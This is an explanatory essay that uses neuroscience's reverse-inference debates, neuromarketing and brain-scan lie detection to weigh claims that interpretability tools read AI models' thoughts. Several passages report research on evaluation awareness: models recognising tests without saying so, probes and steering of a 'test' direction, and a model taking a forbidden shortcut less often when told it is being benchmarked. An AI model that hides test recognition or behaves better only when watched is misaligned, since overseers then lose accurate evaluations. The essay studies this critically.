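# What neuromarketing and brain-scan lie detection teach about commercial claims to read AI models' thoughts

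## What do brain scanners and interpretability tools measure?

Neuromarketing uses brain measurements to find out what consumers want, and brain-scan lie detection uses similar measurements to judge whether someone is telling the truth. Companies have sold both. In May 2010, parties in two court cases offered brain images as evidence of honesty, according to Greely and Wagner's *Reference Guide on Neuroscience*, a chapter written for judges. Interpretability, a younger field, studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or put the knowledge to other practical use. AI developers and startups now also present interpretability tools as a way to see what a language model (the kind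 of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) thinks, believes or intends.

The two cases are comparable because in both, customers have paid for readings of internal activity offered as better evidence than speech or behaviour. Such readings are appealing because a model can recognise a test without disclosing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute trials in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

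### fMRI and EEG

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer the activity of neurons. Firing uses a lot of energy, and nearby vessels respond by carrying more blood, which raises the oxygen supply by more than the tissue's use of it. Haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood, disturbs the scanner's magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen, and this makes the signal fade faster. Fresh blood dilutes the deoxygenated haemoglobin, so the signal lasts longer and the active area looks brighter. The review *Assessment of brainstem function and haemodynamics by MRI* calls this somewhat counterintuitive, because active tissue extracts a smaller share of the oxygen that reaches it than quiet tissue does. Neurons fire within milliseconds, but the blood response peaks roughly five seconds later.

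Every few seconds, the scanner records one number for each voxel, a small block of the head. *Exploring stability-based voxel selection methods in MVPA using cognitive neuroimaging data* describes a set of scans with 40 by 64 by 64 voxels, each about 3.5 millimetres on a side, and a new scan of the whole grid every 2.5 seconds. Greely and Wagner put 80 to 100 billion neurons in a brain of about 1,300 cubic centimetres, so a voxel of that size covers three million neurons or more on average, though density varies a lot by region.

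A single reading means little because the brain is always active. Researchers therefore have a person do two tasks and subtract one set of readings from the other. *Reverse Inference*, a tutorial in Andy's Brain Book for people who analyse scans, gives the example of left-hand button presses minus right-hand ones. Seeing the cue and deciding to press are common to both tasks and should cancel, which leaves a patch in the right motor cortex, the region that moves the left hand. Every voxel also contains noise, and *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes the usual method as repeating the same statistical test at each voxel. Researchers then colour only the voxels whose result passes a threshold. A coloured patch therefore means that the difference between the two tasks was larger there than noise would readily produce; the uncoloured areas were active too. Researchers choose both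 the comparison task and the threshold, which lends some support to the suggestion in Nautilus' *The Trouble with Brain Scans* that the form of these images owes more to human choices than to biology.

Inferring neural activity from blood signals is less reliable than textbooks long assumed. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic, a memory task, a control task and rest, and estimated oxygen use alongside the ordinary fMRI signal. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant change in signal, oxygen use moved the opposite way. On average, oxygen use rose in regions where the signal rose, as the standard account predicts, but barely changed in regions where the signal fell during arithmetic. The estimate of oxygen use comes from a formula that combines several kinds of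 scan, so better methods may well change the 40% figure, but a drop in signal now looks like poor evidence of a drop in activity.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the electric field that large groups of neurons produce together, rather than changes in blood. It tracks this field millisecond by millisecond, so it is better than fMRI for timing brain activity, but it is worse for locating it. Each electrode combines signals from an area of about 10 square centimetres, according to the review *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*. *Evaluation of Task-Related Brain Activity* gives EEG a spatial resolution of 20 millimetres, compared with 3 to 4 millimetres for fMRI.

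Neither method shows whether the brain needed the activity for the task. Andy's Brain Book explains that to find out, researchers usually have to study people with damage to the active region or briefly disrupt that region with a magnetic pulse.

### Inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes each layer as two steps, one that moves information between positions in the text and one that processes each position by itself. Both steps add their results to the list. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. The small open model in the article's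 demonstrations has 34 layers, so it updates the list for each token of a prompt 34 times. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

Anyone who can run the model can copy these numbers exactly and rerun the same text as often as they like. The numbers are read directly, whereas fMRI infers neural activity from changes in blood flow. But researchers still have to work out what the numbers mean. Early work looked for the meaning of single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues explain that this failed because a typical neuron responds to several kinds of thing, in both artificial and biological networks. Researchers now mostly look for patterns across many numbers at once, which they picture as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

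A probe tests for one such pattern. Researchers collect two groups of texts, say some in Spanish and some in French, record the activation each text produces at a chosen layer, and fit a small classifier to tell the groups apart. The simplest version needs no training. It scores a new activation *h* by the product *h* · (*m*₁ − *m*₂), where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average activations of the two groups; a high score means that *h* lies towards the first group. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neuroscientists do much the same with voxels, and have used patterns of activity to tell whether a person was looking at a face, a cat or a house. In both fields, the weakness is that a classifier will use any difference between the groups,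 including ones the researcher never thought about.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, under a penalty or limit that keeps nearly all of the weights *f* at zero. Each direction *d* in the dictionary is a feature. A person or another language model then looks at what activates a feature and names it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the names. Sharkey and colleagues treat describing a component and validating that description as separate steps, and naming a feature is part of the first.

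In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running to see whether the output changes. *J-Space* recounts an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They located a pattern for "spider", which the prompt did not mention, and replaced it with the pattern for "ant". The answer changed from 8 to 6. (They found the patterns with the Jacobian lens, a tool for turning activations into words, which a later section examines.) In another experiment, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to. A probe for Spanish would presumably have succeeded in both cases, although only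 the author question depended on the pattern that the researchers changed.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who describe what happens inside a brain or a model may be making any of four claims. For example, a language model may appear to detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

1. The information is decodable: an observer can tell from the activations whether the model is facing a test or ordinary use.
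2. The system uses the information: what the model does depends on it.
3. The system holds it as a belief: the model takes it to be true that this is a test.
4. The system has an intention: the model behaves well in order to pass.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one above it. A lie involves a belief that the statement is false and an intention to deceive, so a company that sells lie detection is making the strongest claims on the list. A scan alone can establish only what can be decoded from brain activity.

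There is plenty of evidence that evaluation awareness can be decoded from a model's internals. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) was early to report that models form internal representations that separate tests from deployment (real use). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in every model it covered, a probe on at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7, and a random-probe control did not explain the result. Some researchers claim no more than that the two contexts can be decoded. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation awareness" only as a name for information that distinguishes them.

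Even such a modest claim can be wrong. Test questions tend to have a fixed layout and lettered options, while real users tend to write conversationally. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on the open model Llama 3.1 8B to tell such test questions from such user requests, then rewrote ordinary user requests in the format of benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and none of the conversational test items as tests, because it had learned the layout. Devbunova then trained a new probe on a mixture in which format no longer predicted the answer. Its error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and it identified all of the conversational test items. This suggests that the model's activations did contain information about context. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the held-out prompts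 came from the same four collections as the training data, and the new probe may have learned to recognise the collections.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use in its answer. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment, and then rephrased the prompts. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe still separated the rephrased prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

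The team tested directly whether models use the "test" direction by adding it to their activations. Adding it at a single layer had almost no effect in three models. Adding it at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B changed the model's performance on three different tasks, while random directions of matched size did not. On a set of 200 harmful requests, the three-layer intervention changed the share that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the direction can drive behaviour. Whether it normally does so is less clear, because a strong enough intervention may produce effects that the model's own activations never would. The single-layer and three-layer experiments also used different models, so the number of layers may not explain the difference in results. When the team tried a sparse autoencoder on a much smaller model, most of the features that differed between test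 and deployment tracked formatting. Anthropic similarly reports in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

A belief should affect more than one answer. A person who believes an exam is under way will use that fact in many decisions and stop using it when told otherwise. A later section discusses what should count as a belief in a model. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. For instance, a model's probe score did not predict how well the model could identify tests in its answers. If one belief lay behind all six measures, we would expect them to be more closely correlated.

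Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their performance. Telling them what the evaluation measured changed it substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. One explanation is that the agents' behavior depends on what they think the test is for, not just on whether they think it is a test. Another is that they had already recognized the test, so the announcement gave them no new information.

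Intention is the hardest of the four to establish. In November 2026, peralice reported in the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better in order to pass, or it may merely have been trying to do what the task called for, since the added line also told it what the task was about. Hsu and Arnesen's result fits both explanations. Nayan and colleagues' intervention fits the first one badly, at least for the older and smaller Llama, because a push towards "test" made harmful requests more likely to succeed and a push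 towards "deployment" made them less likely to. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to vary whether good conduct helps the model to pass, while keeping its understanding of the task the same, and see whether the good conduct goes away.

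## What does activity in a brain region reveal about a thought?

Neuroscientists debated how to infer mental states from brain activity well before anyone trained a probe on a language model. In most brain-imaging experiments, researchers choose the task, so they have a fair idea of what people in the scanner are doing, and they look for the regions that become active. In a reverse inference, they start from the active region and conclude that a particular mental process took place. Anyone who uses a scan to judge how a person feels about a product, or whether the person is lying, relies on reverse inference.

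### Language and Broca's area

The psychologist Russell Poldrack wrote the analysis from which most later work starts. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of arguments with this form:

1. In the present study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using mental process X.
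3. Therefore, people doing task A were using process X.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 leaves open whether other processes also activate Z. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. An example is concluding that it is raining because rain comes with clouds and there are clouds. The argument would be valid if Z were active only when people used X, but few regions are that specialised.

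An invalid argument can still give some reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose, as Poldrack does, that it rains on 20% of days, that 30% of days are cloudy, and that it never rains without clouds. A cloudy day then has a 0.2/0.3 = 67% chance of rain. Bayes' theorem gives the matching calculation for the brain:

P(X | Z active) = P(Z active | X) × P(X) ÷ [P(Z active | X) × P(X) + P(Z active | not X) × P(not X)]

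P(X) is the prior, the probability that the task engages X, judged before anyone looks at the scan. The same formula is simpler in odds:

odds of X after the scan = odds of X before the scan × P(Z active | X) ÷ P(Z active | not X)

The final ratio is the Bayes factor. It measures selectivity, or how much more often the region is active when the process is occurring than when it isn't.

Poldrack tried this on a familiar pairing, language and Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe. The BrainMap database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. A cube 20 millimetres wide, drawn around a point in the region, was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The ratio of these two rates, the Bayes factor, is about 2.26. If the odds of language were even beforehand, activity in Broca's area raises its probability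 from 50% to 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence. More than half of the comparisons that activated the cube did not involve language.

The factor rose to 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube, which was more selective, and fell to 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. When researchers write "Broca's area", they often mean a region larger than Poldrack's 20-millimetre cube, so many published inferences are probably weaker than the one in the worked example. The table applies the formula to these factors and to a factor of 10, the conventional threshold for strong evidence.

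| Bayes factor | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (40 mm cube) | 16% | 63% | 87% |
| 2.26 (20 mm cube) | 20% | 69% | 90% |
| 4.5 (4 mm cube) | 33% | 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 53% | 91% | 98% |

The prior matters at least as much as the scan. With a prior of 80%, the answer can look confident even when the region is a poor indicator, because most of the confidence comes from the prior. With a prior of 10%, a factor of 10 raises the probability only to about 53%. Unfortunately, people mostly use reverse inference when the task doesn't directly involve the process in question, which is when the prior is low.

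The 69% for Broca's area depends on the database used to calculate it. BrainMap sorts experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "memory", and people may talk to themselves silently during a task filed under another category, which would make the region look less selective than it is. The database also reflects what researchers chose to study. A better database would change the numbers in the formula, but someone would still have to find out how often the region is active without the process. The word labels that researchers attach to a language model's activations need the same check.

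### Swing voters and iPhones

In November 2007, the New York Times published *This Is Your Brain on Politics* (Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues, 2007), an opinion article by a group that included academics and staff of FKF Applied Research, a company that sold marketing studies based on fMRI. The group scanned 20 voters who were open to either party while they looked at photos and videos of the presidential candidates, then inferred the voters' feelings from the brain regions that were active. Photos of Mitt Romney produced activity in the amygdala, which the group interpreted as anxiety about him. People who disliked John Edwards showed activity in the insula, which the group associated with disgust.

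The volunteers also filled in questionnaires before and after the scan. Voters who rated Hillary Clinton unfavourably showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region the team linked to inner conflict. The team suggested that these voters were fighting unacknowledged impulses to like Clinton. It favoured its interpretation of the scan over the voters' own answers, without an independent record of their feelings to show which was right.

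Three days later, the newspaper printed a letter from Poldrack and 16 other neuroscientists (reproduced in Poldrack's slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*). They objected that a brain region is typically involved in many mental states, and that positive emotions and general arousal also activate the amygdala. One signatory, Elizabeth Phelps, told the journal Science that intense smells and sexually arousing images do too (Miller, 2008, *Growing Pains for fMRI*).

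Miller also noted that the scans had shown voters "unengaged" with Barack Obama and John McCain, who went on to win their parties' nominations. Those wins are weak evidence against the method, since 20 swing voters don't choose the nominees and the article said only that the two men had work to do. But inferring from a quiet region that a feeling is missing is unreliable anyway. On Poldrack's figures for Broca's area, finding no activity there would lower the probability that someone was processing language only from 50% to 47%.

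Marco Iacoboni, the lead author, replied in *Brain and politics 2.0* (2008) that activity is a "probabilistic marker" of a mental state. He argued that more than 1,000 papers linked the amygdala with anxiety and fewer than 100 linked it with happiness, so it would be irrational to treat the two readings as equally likely. He added that the critics had made reverse inferences in their own papers, as Poldrack admitted.

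Poldrack's reply, which a Spanish-language blog reposted as *Puedes seguir la discusion sobre Neuropolitica en el blog Neuroethics and Law* (2008), accepted the idea of a probabilistic marker and asked what the probabilities were. A search for "amygdala" and "anxiety" found 1,314 papers, against 88 for "amygdala" and "happiness". But when Poldrack replaced "happiness" with "reward", the search found 585, which cut the ratio from about fifteen to one to about two to one. Researchers had also studied the amygdala's role in anxiety for 30 years and had only recently taken an interest in its role in positive emotion. The number of papers therefore depends on both how often anxiety activates the amygdala and how often scientists have looked, but only the first belongs in the formula. I think Poldrack clearly had the better argument, though Iacoboni was right that the critics' own field had the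 same habit.

Four years later, the newspaper published a similar article, *You Love Your iPhone. Literally* (Lindstrom, 2011), in which the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom described an experiment he had carried out with MindSign, a neuromarketing company. In the scanner, sixteen people heard or saw a ringing and vibrating iPhone. Their insulas became active, which the 2007 article had treated as a sign of disgust, but Lindstrom concluded that they were in love with their phones and not addicted to them.

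Poldrack and 44 colleagues replied in a letter, and the uncut version, Poldrack (2011), *NYT Letter to the Editor*, points out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies. If one task in three activates the insula, then by Bayes' theorem seeing it active can at most triple the probability of love (1 ÷ ⅓ = 3), and only in Lindstrom's best case, where love always activates it. A 5% chance of love before the scan would rise to no more than 15% afterwards. The scan was no better as evidence against addiction, because Poldrack lists craving among the states that engage the insula.

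Lindstrom responded that MindSign had used "standardized answering methods" and had obtained "completely reproducible results". The neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni, who had signed the letter, pointed out that no standard method existed for reading love or addiction from a brain image, and that nobody seemed to have run the experiment twice. Repeating it would not have helped much, because even if ringing phones reliably activate the insula, the meaning of that activity would still be in doubt.

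### Can reverse inference be repaired?

The psychologist Florian Hutzler proposed making the inference only within a task that researchers already understand, by calculating P(X | Z active, task) from earlier data on the same task. This can help a lot. Activity in a region that responds to both fear and strong smells is a poor sign of fear in general, but a good one in an experiment with no smells. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, found nothing wrong with Hutzler's analysis and objected only that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. They tend to use it in new situations where they don't know what to expect. For example, no one had earlier scans from people whose feelings about Mitt Romney were known. Poldrack also disliked reviewers' new phrase "reverse inference fallacy", because the 2006 paper had allowed that such inferences can be useful.

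The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed doing without the prior. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, call this a "likelihoodist" approach, in which researchers consider only whether the activity is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. If anxiety activates a region 60% of the time and boredom does so 10% of the time, activity there favours anxiety over boredom by six to one. This argument is sound and avoids guessing at a prior that nobody knows, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the newspaper articles drew. The same activity might barely favour anxiety over excitement, and the comparison can't reveal a third process that the researcher left out. It also can't establish whether the person is probably anxious, which is what a customer or a court would want to know.

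Yarkoni, Poldrack and others tried to supply the missing numbers on a large scale. Their Neurosynth platform, introduced in 2011, automatically collects the locations of reported activity from published papers, along with the terms that appear more than once in every thousand words. According to Poldrack, when the extraction of locations was checked against a hand-compiled database, it caught 84% of the true entries (its sensitivity) and correctly left out 97% of the non-entries (its specificity). For any point in the brain, Neurosynth estimates how often papers report activity there when they use a term such as "pain" and when they don't. It then applies Bayes' theorem with a prior of 50% for every term. Neurosynth covered more than 14,000 studies by the time Calzavarini and Cevolani wrote.

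In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that other researchers had linked to conflict, effort and much else, is selective for pain. They wrote that, of the processes they compared, only pain could be reliably inferred from activity there. They ranked the terms by z-score, a statistic that grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of an effect. Yarkoni objected in *Still not selective* that such a score doesn't establish the probability of pain given activity there, which could be 95% or 25%.

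The uniform prior was another problem. It gave pain and memory the same probability, 50%, although Calzavarini and Cevolani report that pain features in about 3.5% of the imaging studies and memory in 16%. According to the review *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, researchers who sorted the same studies by hand found that, of those reporting activity in the region, 12% were about pain, 12% about memory, 12% about emotion and 19% about attention. The review concludes that the region is largely unselective for pain.

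Lieberman and Eisenberger may still have found evidence linking this region to pain. If pain accounts for roughly 3.5% of all the studies and 12% of those with activity in this region, then activity makes pain more than three times as likely. (The two percentages come from different ways of sorting studies, so the comparison is rough.) Pain would remain improbable, at about one chance in eight. Activity in a region can therefore be decent evidence for a process but still fall far short of showing that the process occurred. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that a high probability and a large increase in probability are different measures, and that neuroscientists often don't say which they are using.

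Calzavarini and Cevolani think the backlash has gone too far, because reverse inference is useful for finding hypotheses to test. In one of their examples, researchers used Neurosynth to examine the striatum, a deep brain structure that scientists mostly associate with reward. They linked one part of it to working memory and arithmetic, which earlier studies had tended to look for in the cortex. This seems a good use of a weak inference, because a later experiment can show if the link is wrong, and nobody has used it to make a decision about a person in the meantime.

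### From regions to patterns

In 2008, Poldrack hoped that pattern decoding would solve much of the problem. A decoder, the brain-scan counterpart of a probe, classifies patterns across many voxels, and researchers test it on scans that they didn't use to train it. Miller reports that Poldrack would have tested the Romney claim by recording the patterns that spiders, snakes and hypodermic needles evoke, then checking whether Romney's face evokes a similar one. The labelled scans would provide the comparison that the 2007 article lacked.

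Decoders can find differences that a region's average activity hides. Rajeev Raizada and colleagues played the sounds "ra" and "la" to 10 native speakers of English and 10 of Japanese, a language that doesn't distinguish them. In the English speakers, the two sounds produced about the same overall activity in the right auditory cortex but different patterns. The Japanese speakers' patterns did not differ in this way. People who were better at hearing the difference had more distinct patterns, so the decoded information was at least correlated with an ability.

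Weiskopf describes another well-designed case in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*. Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong trained a decoder on scans of people viewing stripes tilted one way or the other. They then showed both sets of stripes at once and asked people to attend to one set. The decoder identified the attended set nearly 80% of the time. The picture was the same whichever set people attended to, so the decoder can't have relied on a difference in the picture.

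The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if an observer can decode information from a brain region, the region represents that information. Weiskopf cites them for the point that a decoder can pick up far more information than the brain uses. For example, activity in primary visual cortex helps decoders tell complex objects apart, although there is little reason to think that this early stage of vision uses that information. Decoders may also rely on activity in the motor cortex to tell two mental tasks apart, simply because the tasks require different button presses.

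The weights that a decoder gives to different voxels can be misleading too. Suppose that voxel A contains a signal plus noise, *A* = *s* + *n*, and that voxel B contains only half of the same noise, *B* = *n*/2. The best decoder calculates *A* − 2*B*, which removes the noise and leaves *s*. It gives B twice the weight of A, although B contains no signal. Weiskopf describes a result of this kind, in which a region with no signal gets double the weight of the informative one. A neuroscientist who used a map of the weights to find the signal would look in the wrong place. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* similarly concludes that decoders are not a reliable guide to what information the brain uses or where it is, partly because the classifier's solution varies from one run to the next.

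Decoding can pick up information that the brain doesn't use, and it can also miss information that is present. For example, decoders can identify which face a macaque is seeing from electrode recordings of single cells in its visual cortex, but not from fMRI, plausibly because the cells that respond alike aren't close enough together.

Weiskopf distinguishes two uses of reverse inference. A functional inference is that the activity carries out the mental process. A predictive inference is only that the activity is a reliable sign of the process, as a blood marker can be a sign of a disease without causing it. Weiskopf allows that a brain signature of deception could be useful in court even if it had nothing to do with how the brain produces a lie. This is correct, so the decoder's dictum is not a problem for someone who only wants predictions. But a sign that works as a by-product may stop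 working when the circumstances change, so someone who relies on it in a new setting has to test it there on people whose true answers are known.

Brain scans are especially easy to over-interpret as evidence of intentions. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues let people choose freely between adding and subtracting, and decoded the choice from scans taken four seconds before people reported being aware of it. Accuracy was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers took this as evidence of an unconscious intention, but a slight leaning towards one option, which isn't yet an intention, might produce the same result.

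*Mental state decoders* (2024), an opinion article in a leading cognitive science journal, is more pessimistic than Weiskopf. It argues that fMRI decoders can't separate the brain's mechanisms from their by-products, that they are probably unsuitable for real-world decisions, and that scientists should spend the time and money elsewhere. The first claim seems right for a decoder used alone, since finding out what the brain relies on requires an intervention. Whether the second is right depends a lot on the decision and on whether the person in the scanner is cooperating.

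### Decoding a story

Language decoding is the best evidence that fMRI can reveal something specific about thought. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* describes work that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published in 2023. Three people each spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to podcasts and radio stories. The researchers used these scans to build a model of how each person's brain responded to words. To decode a new story, the system used GPT-1, an early language model, to propose likely next words. The brain model predicted the activity each candidate would evoke, and the system kept the candidates whose predictions best matched the scan.

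The decoder's output was a paraphrase. One listener heard a narrator describe getting up from an air mattress, pressing against a bedroom window and finding only darkness outside. In the decoder's version, the narrator walks up to a window, opens it, looks out and sees nothing. The decoder did better than chance at 72 to 82% of the time points in the stories. That is not an accuracy rate, because a guess can be better than chance and still be poor. The comparison with the real story makes the result convincing. The fluency of the text is not evidence, because GPT-1 would write fluently without any brain data.

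The decoder also worked, though less well, when people imagined telling a story or watched a silent film. It had been trained only on spoken words, so its success with silent films suggests that it was detecting meaning and not merely sound. People could resist it by silently telling a different story, which reduced its output to gibberish. That would be a serious obstacle to reading an unwilling suspect's thoughts, but hardly a problem for a patient who can no longer speak and wants to be understood.

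Tang and colleagues had many hours of data from the same person, a task close to the one in training, and a record of what the person had heard, all of which the newspaper articles lacked. They did not need to know what any one region was for.

### Testing regions for specificity

Other researchers still want to know what individual regions respond to, and have begun to test selectivity much more strictly. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainTRACE, a system that looks for the parts of the brain that represent a visual concept, such as a hand or a traffic sign. The older approach ranks voxels by how strongly they respond to pictures of the concept. BrainTRACE also compares those responses with responses to pictures of related things, such as beaches and waves for "person surfing", and to edited copies of the originals that remove the concept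 but keep as much of the rest as possible. A voxel scores well if it responds more strongly to the concept than to the alternatives that excite it most.

The team tested 260 concepts. More than 70% of the representations that the older approach had found failed the new test, because the voxels responded strongly to the concept but also to pictures without it. A voxel that seems to represent surfing may be responding to the sea. Devbunova applied the same logic by rewriting prompts, which showed that a probe had learned the layout of test questions.

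The 70% figure is somewhat uncertain because a model trained on real scans predicted the brain's response to most of these pictures, and its errors carry over into the scores. Comparing each voxel with its toughest alternatives is also a strict test, which a region with a real but modest preference could fail. Still, the team checked its findings against measured scans where it could, and the method recovered the regions that neuroscientists already associate with faces, bodies, places and words. Some regions are evidently selective, but researchers had found many others by looking for where the brain responds to a concept, without checking how strongly the same place responds when the concept is absent.

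## Can an analysis find a thought where there is none?

A scan involves so many measurements that an analysis can show activity in a part of the brain where there was none. In the disputes over Broca's area and the insula, both sides assumed the activity was real and disagreed about what it meant.

### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an fMRI experiment on a dead salmon. The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. For each voxel, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, as they would for a human volunteer. They kept the voxels that differed at p < 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries. Of 8,064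 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

Chance explains this easily. If the photographs have no effect, each voxel still has a one in a thousand chance of passing, so we should expect about 8 false hits (8,064 × 0.001). Sixteen is not very surprising, because noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false hits come in clumps. Researchers often blur the data to reduce noise, which makes the clumping worse. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels, which would give about 130 false hits at the same threshold.

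Researchers can correct for the number of tests in two main ways. The first is to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false hit anywhere in the scan. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 8,064 ≈ 0.000006. It is usually too strict for fMRI because it ignores the correlation between neighbouring voxels, and the team used a method that accounts for it. The second way is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of hits that are false. The team tried both, and no voxels remained significant under either, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

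The dead salmon experiment does not prove that fMRI is worthless, though Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* notes that some people like to cite it that way. Discover magazine covered it under the headline *Can a Dead Fish Prove that Modern Brain Studies Are Bunk?* The scan data gave a false result when analyzed with a shortcut, and the right result when analyzed with corrections that every major software package already offered. Bennett and colleagues write in the journal version that the experiment is not an accusation against functional imaging in particular.

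It was a fair criticism of how people were using fMRI, though. The team checked five journals and found that 143 of the 490 relevant fMRI papers from 2008 (29%) had not corrected for multiple comparisons. They suspected that researchers didn't want to risk their results, since correction also hides some real effects. Scientific American reports that the uncorrected share had fallen to about 10% by 2012. That figure may be too low, because *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 papers from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

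### Problems that remained after correction

Correction limits how many voxels pass by luck, but it doesn't make the effects in the surviving voxels accurate. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. They argued that neither measure is reliable enough to allow this. Reliability is the extent to which a repeat measurement agrees with the first, and it sets a ceiling:

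highest correlation to expect = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Two measures with reliabilities of 0.7 should therefore correlate at no more than about 0.7, even if the things they measure are perfectly linked.

The main problem, according to Vul's team, was circular analysis. Researchers searched the brain for voxels whose activity correlated strongly with a personality score, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Suppose a study has 16 people and no voxel has any real link with personality. A voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.74 to pass p < 0.001, and about 100 voxels in 100,000 will do so by chance. The study would report an average correlation above 0.74 for a link that doesn't exist. Choosing the voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half removes the problem.

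In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but put most of the blame on small samples combined with strict thresholds. The example also supports this explanation, because with 100 people a correlation would need to be only 0.32 to pass. Correcting for multiple comparisons in a small study makes the surviving effects look bigger, since only very large correlations can pass.

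Some of the corrections were faulty. Most studies that make a correction apply it to clusters of voxels. Researchers first keep every voxel that passes a lenient cut-off, then test whether any connected group of them is larger than noise would produce. Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson checked this method in *Cluster failure* (2016) by analysing scans of people at rest as if there had been a task, so any effect they found was a false alarm. They ran 3 million group analyses with the three main software packages, and 5% should have given a false alarm. With a cut-off of p < 0.01 for single voxels, the rate was often 50% or more, and Reimers (2016), in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*, quotes a worst case of 70%. A cut-off of p < 0.001 gave far fewer false alarms, though usually still more than 5%.

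The packages' formulas assumed that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance, and at the same rate throughout the brain. Neither assumption holds in real scans. A permutation test avoids both by shuffling the data many times to see how large clusters get by chance. Its false-positive rate was close to 5% in most of the analyses.

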